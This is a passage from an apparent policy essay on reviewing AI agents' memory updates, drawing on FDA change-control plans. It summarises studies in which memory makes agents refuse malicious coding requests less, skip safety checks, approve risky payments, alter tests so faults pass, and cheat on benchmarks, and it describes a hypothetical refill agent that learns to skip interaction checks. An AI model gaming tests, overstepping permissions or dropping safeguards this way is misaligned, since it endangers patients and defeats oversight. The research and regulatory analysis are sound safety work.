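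Much of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish self-improvement from recursive self-improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, put changes to weights, prompts, memory and code in a single category of persistent change. Recursion also requires the procedure for finding improvements to get better. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) similarly counts refined memories as self-improvement while the improvement procedure stays fixed. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) defines an agent as a fixed model plus a changing inventory of tools, strategies and memories, and measures whether the agent improves on interactions outside its training. In this literature, at least, an agent can improve itself without changing its weights.

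AQuA is also recursive if its record makes it better at finding improvements. Chen and colleagues describe a swap test that could settle this. Researchers would run the system once with an early version of its record and once with a late version, using the same starting trading model and computing budget. If the late record led to better models, the improvement procedure would have improved without any change in the weights. The comparison with the conventional model can't show this, because it only measures the final product. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only 4 had compared earlier and later procedures under matched conditions.

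The precautions in AQuA matter more to a reviewer than the label. A system might accidentally use information from the future, get an excellent score and store the result as a success. Later rounds would then build on it. Guo and colleagues warn that the process can "amplify an undetected error as readily as a genuine discovery". They let the record change freely but restrict what the system can do with it. People fix the data and the scoring program in advance, and the agent can only choose from permitted operations. For the forecasting system, they also hold back a final test period, which they score once and never show to the agent.

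This may be the best practical version of the data position. The clinic could add code that refuses any renewal without a completed interaction check. The agent could then save its heuristic without affecting any renewals. But the code only protects against dangers somebody foresaw. The agent might instead learn to run the check and dismiss its warnings, and the clinic would need another rule for that.

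### Who would ask for review?

Anyone who requires review also has to decide who should seek it. If Anthropic changed the instructions for its dreaming process, it would affect how agents write memories for many customers, and it could test the change as it would any other release. When clinic staff replace the list of stocked drugs, the clinic can check the list itself. A user who tells her own assistant to call her by a nickname shouldn't need anyone's approval. But if an employee tells an agent shared by the whole firm that invoices under $5,000 don't need a second signature, the firm should approve that note, even though the employee wrote it, because the firm's money is at stake.

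It isn't obvious who would seek review of the heuristic about skipping checks. The clinicians only approved individual requests. The developer may have told the agent to save useful lessons without knowing what they would be, and the clinic turned the memory on. The agent wrote the heuristic, but a licensing board can't hold it accountable.

This is a serious problem for the comparison with the prescribing system. The nurse who made the allergy entry thought it was true and can explain it if someone asks. The agent's heuristic became a working rule without any person judging whether it was sensible.

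A defender of the data position could reply that plenty of data has no human author. A bank's computer calculates credit scores and the bank is responsible for them, so the clinic can be responsible for whatever its agent saves. The clinic probably should be liable. But the bank can test its scoring formula in advance, and the formula only ever produces a number, while an agent that writes its own lessons can produce almost any instruction. Making the clinic liable gives it a reason to check those instructions, which supports some kind of review.

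The current rules don't help the clinic much. SB 53 puts its duties on whoever trained a frontier model, and the EU guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only after a very large training run. A clinic that rents a model has done neither. It would have to agree with the developer, probably by contract, on who checks the rules that the agent writes. The clinic knows its patients and can read the notes, while the developer knows how the agent decides what to save and can fix a fault for every customer at once. If the same shortcut appeared in forty clinics, the developer would be the most likely to spot it, but only if the clinics let it see what their agents had saved.

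## The case for approving a range of changes in advance

The clinic and the developer could settle much of this before the agent handles its first refill by agreeing on which kinds of memory update it may make, how to test each kind, and which results would block an update. Updates that met these terms could take effect without human review, and a person would review any others first.

People who favour advance approval accept that a memory note can change an agent as much as new code can, and that nobody can formally review every note. They therefore want the reviewer to approve a range of changes once, together with the method for staying within it.

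The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out this idea in unusual detail. Companies need its permission to sell many medical devices, and an AI model inside a device can keep improving as new data arrives. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a company describes future changes when it applies to sell the device and can later make them without applying again. The FDA took about seven years to develop this approach, starting from rules for ordinary software.

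### When a software change needs a new application

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), an application showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company must file another 510(k) before making a major change to what the device is for, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), FDA's guidance on applying this rule to software, treats every software edit as a design change, even if the engineers call it a patch or a tweak.

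If the edit only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the device to the specification that the FDA already cleared, the company usually just keeps a record of its reasoning. Otherwise, the company probably needs a new 510(k) if the edit creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, changes a safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance.

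The size of the edit matters much less than its effect. Putting a new company logo on every screen may mean editing many parts of the code, but the FDA would probably expect only a record. In another FDA example, a surgical robot stops moving when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The company loosens that limit to prevent unnecessary stops and concludes from its own analysis that the extra movement is safe. The company still needs a new 510(k), because it has changed a safeguard against serious injury. The refill agent's heuristic about skipping interaction checks similarly weakens a safeguard because the safeguard had seemed unnecessary.

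If the risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the company must file with the FDA even when its routine tests go well. The FDA also advises judging a risk by its severity alone when nobody can estimate how likely it is, which is common with software faults. A clinic faces much the same problem with a new note, since it can't easily estimate how often the agent will misapply it.

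Significant improvements need an application too. A company that releases a major update every year or two can manage this, but a device that learns from each month's patients might need a new application every month.

### Locked and adaptive software

The FDA addressed this problem in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Until then, it had typically cleared only locked algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan could get a different reading in June than in March.

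The FDA divides adaptation into learning, when the algorithm works out how to change, and updating, when the new version goes into use. A company can test the new version between these two stages. Some agents, such as Hermes, have a similar gap between saving a note and loading it.

It is less obvious whether an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory is locked or adaptive. If the input is only the refill request, the agent is adaptive, because a newly saved rule may change how it treats the same request. If the input also includes everything the agent retrieves from memory, the agent is locked, apart from any randomness in how its model picks words. The definition could therefore support people who see memory as data as easily as their opponents. But the FDA's concern was that a device in use might give a different output from the version the agency had cleared. A patient who asks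 for the same refill twice would notice that difference whether it came from the agent's weights or its memory.

The FDA proposed that companies submit two documents with an adaptive device. The first would describe how the algorithm might change, setting a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The second would describe how the company would make each change and control its risks. The region could include some new uses. In one example, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves worrying scans up the radiologist's queue. Once it passed an agreed accuracy threshold, it could also alert the nurses. Turning a tool for tracking how scars heal into one for diagnosing melanoma would fall outside the region, because a mistake would be far more dangerous.

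The same paper lists software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device, including programs for administering a clinic and some limited clinical decision support. An agent that issues renewals by itself doesn't clearly belong in either group. A clinic can use the method without settling that question.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA warned in 2019 that it might need new legal powers. Congress provided them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on food, drugs and devices. Under the section, now U.S. Code *§ 360e–4*, a company needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't sell a poor device on the promise that it will learn. The section isn't limited to AI, and the FDA issued separate draft guidance in August 2024 on plans for devices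 without AI, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*.

FDA's detailed advice for AI devices is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, published in December 2024 and reissued under the same title in August 2025. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found the 2024 version close to the 2023 draft, except that it covers all AI and not only machine learning. Summaries of the reissue by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) and in Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* describe the same main limits and the same steps for deciding whether to apply again.

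The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change the company intends to make, the reason for it, and the performance expected afterwards. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Typical changes are better accuracy after retraining on more data of the same type, support for more kinds of camera or scanner, and better results for a particular group of the patients the device already serves.

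The modification protocol then explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers four things:

- how the company collects new data, and how it keeps the test data away from the people developing the model
- which parts of the device it retrains, and what prompts it to do so
- which tests a new version must pass, and with what scores
- how it releases the update, informs users and watches for problems

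The company has to link every planned change to particular tests. If a change fails its tests and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the result and doesn't release the change. The tests should also cover functions the change wasn't supposed to affect. Many of the rules that Tayebati and colleagues' agents wrote would have failed such a test.

The third part is the impact assessment, where the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. Making an alarm slightly less sensitive might be safe, and so might letting it accept readings from a less precise sensor, but an alarm with both changes could miss emergencies that it would have caught with only one of them.

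### Which changes can go in a plan

The 2024 guidance is stricter than the 2019 proposal about changes to a device's purpose. A planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it serves. The FDA thinks it would be hard to judge in advance whether a device would stay safe in a new role. In the newer version of the feeding-tube example, the plan covers better detection and use with more X-ray machines, but not alerts to nurses. If the company also trained the software to find collapsed lungs, it would have to apply again, even if the software found them just as accurately.

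Companies must also say whether software will make each change automatically or a person will take part. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex and suggests setting boundaries on how far they can go. This part of the guidance is the closest to agent memory, since agents usually save notes without asking anyone. It is also one of the vaguest parts, because the FDA gives no worked example of such a boundary and advises companies to discuss automatic updates with it before applying.

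A change can be global, meaning the same on every device, or local, meaning it differs by hospital or patient. For local changes, the company explains which conditions justify the difference. In one of the FDA's examples, a company takes software that recommends ventilator settings and retrains it for patients with a certain disorder at the sites that treat them.

Most memory updates are local, so two clinics that install identical agents in January may have quite different ones by June. A developer that tests the agent at one clinic can't assume the results hold at the other. The developer estimates how often it will make changes, which can be anywhere from once a year or less to continuously.

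### A patient monitor with fewer false alarms

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is an intensive care program that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more real emergencies.

The plan limits how much lower the retrained program's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may be than the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but if the original detects 95% and the permitted loss is 2 percentage points, the company must show that the retrained program still detects at least 93%. The retrained program must also give significantly fewer false alarms.

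Say the new version detects 94.5% of the emergencies in the test recordings. If there were 1,000 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity starts at about 93.1%, and it passes. With only 400 emergencies, the same score gives an interval that starts at about 92.3%. The company can't rule out too large a loss, so it can't release the update. (This treats the original's 95% as exact, which makes passing a little easier than it would really be.)

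If the new version passes, the company updates the label, tells users and records the change. It doesn't apply again.

In a second scenario, retraining doesn't improve sensitivity or reduce false alarms, but the company notices that the program can now recognise trouble before it starts. In the FDA's 2019 version of the example, the warning comes 15 minutes early. The company needs to submit a new application before it can advertise the program as predicting emergencies, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

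### Three routes for a change

A company with an authorised plan can therefore make a significant change without a new application if the plan lists the change and the company follows the protocol. Any other significant change needs a new application. Minor changes, such as a new logo, never needed permission, so the plan doesn't need to cover them. The company records both minor changes and those it makes under the plan in its own files.

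A change on the list must also be made the way the plan describes. In the ventilator example, the company retrains the software for the planned group of patients but can't use the planned reference standard, its method for deciding what the correct answer was in each case. Because it uses a different one, it has to apply again, even though the change itself is the one the plan described.

The company will also generally need a new application to alter the plan. Otherwise, it could widen its own limits whenever an update fell outside them. An agent's plan needs the same protection. If the clinic kept the plan in the agent's memory, the agent could edit the rules about which edits it may make. The clinic should store the plan where the agent can read it but not change it.

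### Which earlier version to compare with

Suppose a company compares each update of the monitor with the version just before it and accepts a loss of up to one percentage point in sensitivity. Ten updates could each pass and together lower its sensitivity from 95% to 85%. If the company instead compares each update with the original 95%, the second one-point loss fails.

The choice of baseline therefore matters for drift. Under the FDA's 2017 version of the rule, a company compares every change with the device in its most recently cleared application, however many smaller changes it has made since. Once the changes add up to something significant, the company must submit a new application, even if no single change would have required one.

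For changes under a plan, the FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the original and the last modified version. The second comparison catches updates that undo earlier improvements. If earlier updates had raised the monitor's sensitivity from 95% to 98% and the next one brought it back to 95%, the monitor would be as sensitive as the original, but hospitals would miss three more emergencies in every hundred than with the previous version.

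The U.S. Code has a similar rule for later applications. A company that wants to show its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA cleared or approved before any changes were made under a plan. According to the FDA, the changed version becomes eligible for comparison only after the agency has cleared it in a later application. The baseline can still get worse if the agency accepts a small loss each time, but at least someone outside the company has looked at each step.

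An agent's developer would need to keep the baseline in runnable form. For the refill agent, that means a copy of the memory store from the day of the last review and a record of which model and code the agent used. The memory system's version history may not go back far enough, so a clinic that reviewed its agent in January might have nothing to compare it with in June unless it had saved its own copy. If the developer has replaced the model since January, the clinic should also run the January notes with the new model, so that it can tell whether the notes or the model caused a difference.

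### Planned changes in EU and Colorado law

The EU's AI Act uses the same idea for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices and tools for hiring or lending. A provider must assess such a system before selling it and again after any substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

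Article 43(4) is a more promising basis for reviewing memory than the EU's compute test for modified models, because it refers to systems that continue to learn and doesn't mention weights. It could plausibly cover an agent that learns by saving notes. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

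Colorado's 2024 AI act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, had a similar exclusion. A change that resulted from continued learning didn't count as an "intentional and substantial modification" if the deployer had determined it in advance, in its first impact assessment, and the technical documentation included it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the clinic in the refill example. In the EU, the provider determines the changes in advance instead. Colorado's legislature replaced the act with a narrower law in May 2026, before it took effect, so its exclusion is now useful mainly as a model.

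### A plan for an agent's memory

The three parts of a device plan carry over to memory fairly easily:

| Part of the plan | Patient monitor | Refill agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain to reduce false alarms | Save patients' contact preferences and merge duplicate notes, but never alter interaction checks or approvals |
| Modification protocol | Test on recordings kept from the developers, with a limit on lost sensitivity | Run sample requests with the old and new memory, and block the update if the agent misses a known dangerous interaction |
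| Impact assessment | Weigh fewer alarms against missed emergencies, and check how planned changes combine | Check what the permitted notes could lead the agent to do together |

The description would also specify which patients each change would affect. The agent could automatically save a patient's preference for morning calls, and the note would apply only to that patient. A rule that affected every patient would need more testing or a person's approval. No change could go beyond the agent's intended use. Under the plan, an agent that processes renewals couldn't start choosing different drugs, however good its choices were.

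The clinic would have to keep its sample requests out of the agent's memory, just as device companies hide test data from their developers. Otherwise the agent could save the answers and pass without becoming any safer. The protocol should also say what to do if something goes wrong later. The FDA suggests that companies consider whether they have criteria for returning a device to a previous version. The clinic could decide in advance that after one skipped check, it would restore the last reviewed memory and stop the agent from saving anything new until someone had investigated.

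The impact assessment is probably the hardest part to carry over. The company that makes the monitor may plan two or three changes and can study how they interact. An agent can save hundreds of notes, and ordinary ones can combine badly. It might save one note that a patient takes calls only in the morning, and another that staff shouldn't make calls then because the phones are busy. The agent could follow both and never tell the patient about a problem with the prescription. A memory of 400 notes has 79,800 pairs, too many to check by hand, so the clinic would have to test the whole memory together.

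It also has to be clear who writes the plan. The FDA has the manufacturer write it, even for changes that differ from one hospital to the next. An agent's developer could likewise write a standard plan, and each clinic could make it stricter.

### Lessons that nobody listed

Critics can object that this works for devices because their changes are predictable. The monitor's manufacturer knows it will retrain one model for one task. A developer turns on an agent's memory because the developer doesn't know what the agent will need to learn, so a list of specific changes would leave out the most useful lessons.

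The FDA's examples contain part of an answer. Nobody foresaw that the monitor would learn to give early warnings, but the plan only needed to make clear that unforeseen changes go to a reviewer. An agent's plan could likewise list a few kinds of update that are safe to make automatically and hold everything else for review. The clinic would then have to wait to use some good lessons, just as patients would have to wait for the monitor's early warnings.

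An agent's memory updates are harder to sort than a device company's changes. The company decides in advance what it will change, and its engineers know whether a change is on the list. The agent writes its notes as free text, and a program or another model would have to sort them. "Mr Lee hates delays" looks like a contact preference, but the agent might take it as a reason to rush his interaction check. A sorter that classified notes by subject would let it through.

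The clinic could reduce this problem by restricting the form of the notes. If the agent could record a contact preference only by choosing morning, afternoon or evening from a menu, it could not save a sentence about delays. The developer could then test all three settings in advance. Menus like this make the range of possible changes small enough to approve, but they remove some of the flexibility that made memory attractive.

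How much that matters depends on the agent's job. Much of what a refill agent needs to remember is routine, such as phone times, opening hours and which pharmacy a patient uses, and a plan could cover most of it. A plan would suit a research agent like AQuA much less well, because the agent's useful lessons are discoveries nobody could have listed. For such an agent, it makes more sense to approve in advance what it may do with its lessons, as Guo and colleagues did.

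## How far memory changes behaviour

The case for advance approval, like the case for each of the other two positions, depends on how much a saved note changes what an agent does. If most notes have little effect, a clinic can let them through and test the agent occasionally. If an ordinary note can make the agent skip a safety check, the clinic has good reason to review notes before the agent uses them. Most experiments on this question keep the model's weights fixed and compare the agent's behaviour with and without added memory.

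A comparison run without memory is easy to skip but essential for measuring how memory changes an agent's behaviour. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an email agent on 1,867 real messages from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company, in the months before it collapsed. Unsafe replies piled up over time both with and without memory, because the emails themselves had become more frequent and more sensitive. Without the comparison run, the pattern would have looked like damage from the agent's growing memory.

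### A coding agent that refused less

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest effects. The researchers ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that turns its past attempts into written strategies, on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model for programming. The agent went through 50 ordinary software tasks three times and saved what it learned. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious software from the RedCode-Gen test, with and without the saved memory in its prompt.

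The model refused 159 of the requests (99.4%) without the memory and 87 (54.4%) with it. It produced the harmful code for 1 request (0.6%) without the memory and 33 (20.6%) with it. The memory came entirely from routine programming, and no attacker had touched it.

It is less clear what in the memory caused the change. The model without memory received a single line describing it as a helpful coding assistant. The other version received that line, a long block of strategies and a request to use them to complete the current task. The drop in refusals could be due to the content of the strategies, the amount of added text, or the encouragement to complete the task. A run with the same amount of unrelated text would have helped separate these explanations.

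There is some evidence that the wording around the notes affects the agent's behaviour. When the researchers told the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide independently, refusals recovered to 66.9% and attack success fell to 13.1%. This offers the clinic limited reassurance, since any real scaffold also wraps its notes in some kind of instruction, and the agent still refused far less often than it had without memory.

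### Memory and self-training on the same test

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had changed their own weights. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems, solves them, checks the answers by running the code and trains on the results. The researchers used RedCode-Gen on two of these models, and on a second model with memory, so the two kinds of change can be set side by side:

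| What changed | Model | Refused before | Refused after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 45.0 |
| Memory | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3% | 11.9% | 34.4 |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31.3% | 0.6% | 30.7 |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 32.5% | 5.0% | 27.5 |

Memory caused the larger falls in percentage points, but the two self-trained models rarely refused to begin with. Self-training removed 98% and 85% of the models' initial refusals, while memory removed 45% and 74%. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which kind of change is more dangerous. But it is evidence against the idea that memory changes are inherently minor, since they did about as much damage as training on this test.

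Self-training had a milder effect on HarmBench, a broader set of 400 harmful requests, where the share of safe answers from four Absolute Zero models fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 points. The researchers ran no memory agent on HarmBench, so the large changes in the table may be partly due to the use of RedCode-Gen. They found no harmful content in the data the models had trained on. An agent can apparently become less safe by practising harmless work, whether it stores what it learns in notes or in weights.

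A better experiment would start with two copies of the same agent, save a set of experiences as notes in one, and train the same experiences into the weights of the other. These two changes are the clinic's updates 5 and 6.

### When past ratings reward the wrong action

The refill agent's heuristic about skipping checks came from a record of what clinicians had approved. Shao and colleagues tested something similar with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw a new request and six invented past interactions, three rated highly and three rated poorly. In one service agent's memory, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining company policy only 2%. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent refunded the customer's last order. In a medical case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured someone with a gunshot wound and suggested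 deep breathing.

The seven models took the wrong action in 191 of 280 attempts (68%) in one run with memory, and none did so without it. GPT-5 took the wrong action in 14 of its 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, including its own, and human judges disagreed with it on no more than two cases per model.

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated the experiment with 11 newer models in version 1.5 of a longer report on AI risks, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, with ten cases in each area:

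| Area | 11 models without memory | 11 models with memory | GPT-5.2 with memory | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with memory | Gemini 3 Pro with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The newer models were hardly safer as a group. The seven models from 2025 had averaged 80% in sales, 90% in service, 71% in medicine and 31% in finance. But results changed a lot between versions of some models, for better and for worse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had failed 23 of the 40 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed none. GPT-5 had passed every sales case, while GPT-5.2 failed all ten.

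Memory accounts for only about 33 points of the 81% unsafe rate in sales, because ten of the 11 models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of sales cases without memory. All seven models in the earlier study were safe in sales without memory, so the cases or the judging may have changed between the two studies.

Memory had the least effect in finance. Shao and colleagues think this is because high stakes trigger a model's safety training. When a user asked about stealing a grandmother's retirement savings, Claude Sonnet 4 refused, noting that the successful investments in its memory had involved people's own money. But stakes are at least as high in medicine, where memory made 10 of the 11 newer models less safe. Memory may have had less effect in finance because the requests were more obviously wrong.

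In both studies, the researchers wrote the memories by hand and made the record very lopsided. The results therefore measure how far a model will follow a bad record, not how often an agent in real use would collect one. *MemEvoBench* (2026) has the same limitation because its agents start with contaminated memory. Attacks on them succeeded 76% of the time in the first round and 80% in the third. When simulated users also gave biased feedback, the rate rose from 72% to 88%.

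Shao and colleagues let one customer-service agent, on Qwen2.5-72B, build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about as safe as before until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. The logs show that shortly before the drop, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The self-trained models had declined gradually over 200 training steps. If this difference is typical, monthly tests would be more likely to miss the start of a decline caused by memory than one caused by training. However, this was a single simulation in which the same model also played the customers and an AI evaluator gave the ratings. One of the rating prompts gave top marks only to a sales agent that lied about a drone, so at least part of the setup pushed agents towards bad behaviour.

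### Notes from harmless chores

An agent could also write itself a harmful note after a reasonable conversation. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) looked for this, mainly in Anthropic models. An agent started a small programming chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session, it received the note and a much riskier task, such as a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The agent could discover the problem if it looked.

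Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead unsafely less than 1% of the time. When they had their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of attempts, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Permission given during programming tasks carried over just as strongly to everyday tasks. The agents also skipped checks that the user had never mentioned and that they could have run themselves.

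An agent can misapply a lesson from a conversation because it makes an error when writing the note or when reading it. Liang and colleagues distinguish the situations in which the lesson is appropriate from the situations that the note covers. The agent makes a writing error if the note covers situations in which the lesson isn't appropriate, as when "no need to check with me" about one file becomes "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". It makes a reading error if it applies the note in a situation that the note doesn't cover.

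Suppose a lesson is right only under the conditions in which it was learned, and the note leaves those conditions out. If one in five later tasks doesn't meet them, an agent that follows the note exactly will go wrong on 20% of its tasks. It would have made none of these mistakes if the note had included the conditions. The refill agent's heuristic has this flaw, because clinicians approved repeat requests that had passed an interaction check, and the agent saved the approval without mentioning the check.

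To separate the two errors, the researchers gave some agents the full transcript of the original conversation instead of a note. A transcript records exactly what happened, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of attempts with transcripts, and usually more often with notes. Keeping transcripts is therefore safer on the whole, but it doesn't eliminate unsafe actions. When the task was to carry out a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a transcript or a note. The clinic's script for renewing prescriptions in batches would create that sort of task.

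In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions on software with correct, locked code and outdated tests, so the right repair was to update the test. They then met 50 cases where the code was broken and the test was right. In one, a permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In 82% of attempts with its own note, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with a transcript. The software would then have passed its tests with the security hole still in it.

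Notes can also distort an agent's judgement. After users complained that earlier feedback had missed their errors, Opus 4.7 saved notes about being rigorous, and later reported non-existent flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Requests for kindness had weaker effects on some tasks. After such requests, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of wrong mathematical solutions, up from 22%, and only two of five models graded flawed olympiad proofs more generously.

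Stronger models were not reliably safer. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tests only by cheating, four Claude models cheated 28% to 30% of the time without memory. Notes from the test-repair sessions raised that rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5, 19 for Opus 4.7 and 45 for Opus 4.8. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18% to 19%, but with notes about rigour it still rejected 54% of sound arguments. Sonnet 4.6 is a successor to Sonnet 4.5, which had ignored every misleading record in the Shanghai tests. The two studies set very different tasks, so Anthropic's models have not necessarily got worse, but a perfect score on one memory test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

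Liang and colleagues chose later tasks where the notes were bound to be wrong, and they loaded each note automatically, without a retrieval step that might have left it out. Their rates therefore describe what happens once an agent reads a note that is wrong for the task. A clinic would also need to know how often agents read such notes, and the researchers leave tests with real users and long histories for later.

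### What happens as memory grows

A clinic's agent would have hundreds of notes, most of them irrelevant to any one request. To test whether the size of the memory matters, Al-Tawaha and colleagues simulated a medical practice's assistant that handled refills, lab results and scheduling. They paused it after every 200 interactions and gave it the same 40 requests, using a read-only copy of its memory. Because the requests never changed, any trend had to come from the memory. They counted a failure only if the answer was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and contained unsafe material traceable to something in the memory.

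Failure rates generally rose as memory grew. For systems that searched widely through old records, they reached 30% to 50% in both this simulation and a similar one of a university registrar's office. A system that kept only recent exchanges stayed at roughly 10% to 20% throughout. Typical failures were passing one patient's details to another and using an old address after someone had corrected it. The upward trend mostly persisted when the researchers shuffled the order of the interactions, so the content of the agent's memory seems to matter more than the order in which it was stored.

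The absolute rates are inflated because the researchers picked requests that had already caused at least one system to fail in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The researchers' count also excludes requests that memory made safer, so it doesn't measure the net effect. In a separate comparison, however, agents with memory produced more unsafe answers overall.

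Systems that retrieved summaries tended to fail more often than systems that retrieved the original text, but the eight systems differed in many other ways, so this isn't strong evidence that summaries caused the failures. In one example, a summary merged two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000, a figure that no single record contained. The clinic's nightly consolidation of 400 notes into 12 rules runs the same risk.

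The same study also tested newer models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its memory in plain text files on the user's computer, and in a similar program called SecLaw. Each agent followed a workflow note that it had written earlier and that could expose passwords. The researchers varied only the amount of unrelated memory around the note. Exposure became more common as they added up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer chat. The effect was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw (two of 20 test tasks) but reached 30% on SecLaw (six of 20).

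### Bad examples in the prompt and in training

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If bad examples in memory had the same effect, one wrong lesson about refills could make the agent behave badly on unrelated tasks.

Afonin and colleagues found that examples in the prompt can cause emergent misalignment without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when this happens by showing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports, either as earlier answers by an assistant or as documents to consult. They then asked it 64 other questions, many of them about neither subject. Misaligned answers were 30 to 32 percentage points more common when the model saw the examples as an assistant's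 answers. When it saw them as documents, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. Explicitly asking the model to continue in the same style raised the rate for the financial documents from zero to 68%, but had no effect when the examples were safe.

So it may matter whether a scaffold presents a memory as a record of what happened or as the way the agent does things. The source of the text can matter too. xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers up to 35% of the time when the bad examples appeared as its own earlier replies, but less than 2% of the time when a tool returned them. An agent built on a model like that might be safer if it opened its memory files with a tool than if its scaffold pasted them in as past conversation, though the study didn't test saved notes.

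Several models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, showed no effect. This is reassuring about plainly harmful examples, but less so about memory in general, because Opus 4.8's cheating rose by 45 points after it wrote notes about repairing tests. It seems able to ignore reckless advice but still apply a sensible-looking rule where it doesn't fit.

Fine-tuning can spread bad behaviour from very little data. In the Shanghai report's training experiments, two open models became markedly more dishonest even when only 1% of their training examples contained wrong medical answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad advice or insecure code, then used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the training data. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the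 fine-tuned model's answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They found no such pattern when they prompted a model to act evil instead of fine-tuning it.

This is a reason to doubt that the clinic's updates 5 and 6 would have the same effects, even though any context can in theory be restated as a change in weights. The agent might handle Monday's refills identically with the 12 rules or the trained add-on, but handle an unusual request differently. However, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning with instructions to play a character, and working notes may affect behaviour differently from both.

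### What agents gain from memory

Developers accept some of these risks because memory can make an agent better at its job. The coding agent that refused fewer malicious requests also solved more ordinary tasks, going from 46% to 60% of a 50-task set. That is a difference of seven tasks, and the true gain could be much smaller or larger. The agent had also practised on 50 tasks from the same benchmark, so the researchers may have graded it partly on problems it had already attempted. The SkillsBench results showed that memory doesn't always help.

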